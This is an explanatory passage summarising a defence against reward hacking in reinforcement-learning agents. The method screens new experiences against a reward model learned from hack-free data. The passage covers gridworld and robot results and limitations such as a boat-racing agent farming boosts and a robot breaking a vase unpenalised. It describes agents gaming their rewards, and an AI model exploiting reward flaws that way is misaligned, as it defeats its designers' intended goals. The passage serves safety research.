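Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that has no penalty weight. Modification-considering value learning controls which experiences an agent learns from. It works with agents that store their experiences as transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent first learns a reward model and value estimates from data without any hacking. Later, whenever a reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program does the following:

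1. Make two copies of the agent. Train one with the new transition and one without it, for the same number of steps (5,000 by default in the gridworlds).
2. Simulate both resulting policies and score them with the agent's current reward model and value estimates.
3. Store the transition if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, discard it and restart the run.

In Box Moving, the copy that learns from the 5-point bonus moves toward the bottom of the grid. The reward model comes from a world without that bonus, so it gives this copy a lower score, and the program discards the transition.

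In the four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. The simulations in step 2 used the true rules of each environment, but a learned model worked equally well in Box Moving.

Much of the method's success depends on the hack-free data. Without that data, the agent in Box Moving hacked its reward just as an ordinary agent does. For the gridworlds, the data came from the safe versions, which a designer can build only if they already know the flaw. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the hack. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after the first stage and training the agent on its predictions without screening. This simpler method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.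 Screening made the clearest difference in Absent Supervisor, where performance collapsed without it.

Screening needs examples of acceptable behaviour but no baseline policy. It uses the examples to judge rewards, whereas an occupancy penalty uses them to limit where the agent goes. Under screening, the agent can therefore move far from past behaviour if it finds rewards of a familiar kind there. Screening offers no protection if the reward model already rewards the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent keeps collecting boosts instead of following the track.

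Screening also misses side effects that the reward leaves out, but an occupancy penalty can catch them. If a robot breaks a vase and its reward stays the same, the reward model's prediction is correct, so the program stores the transition without checking it.
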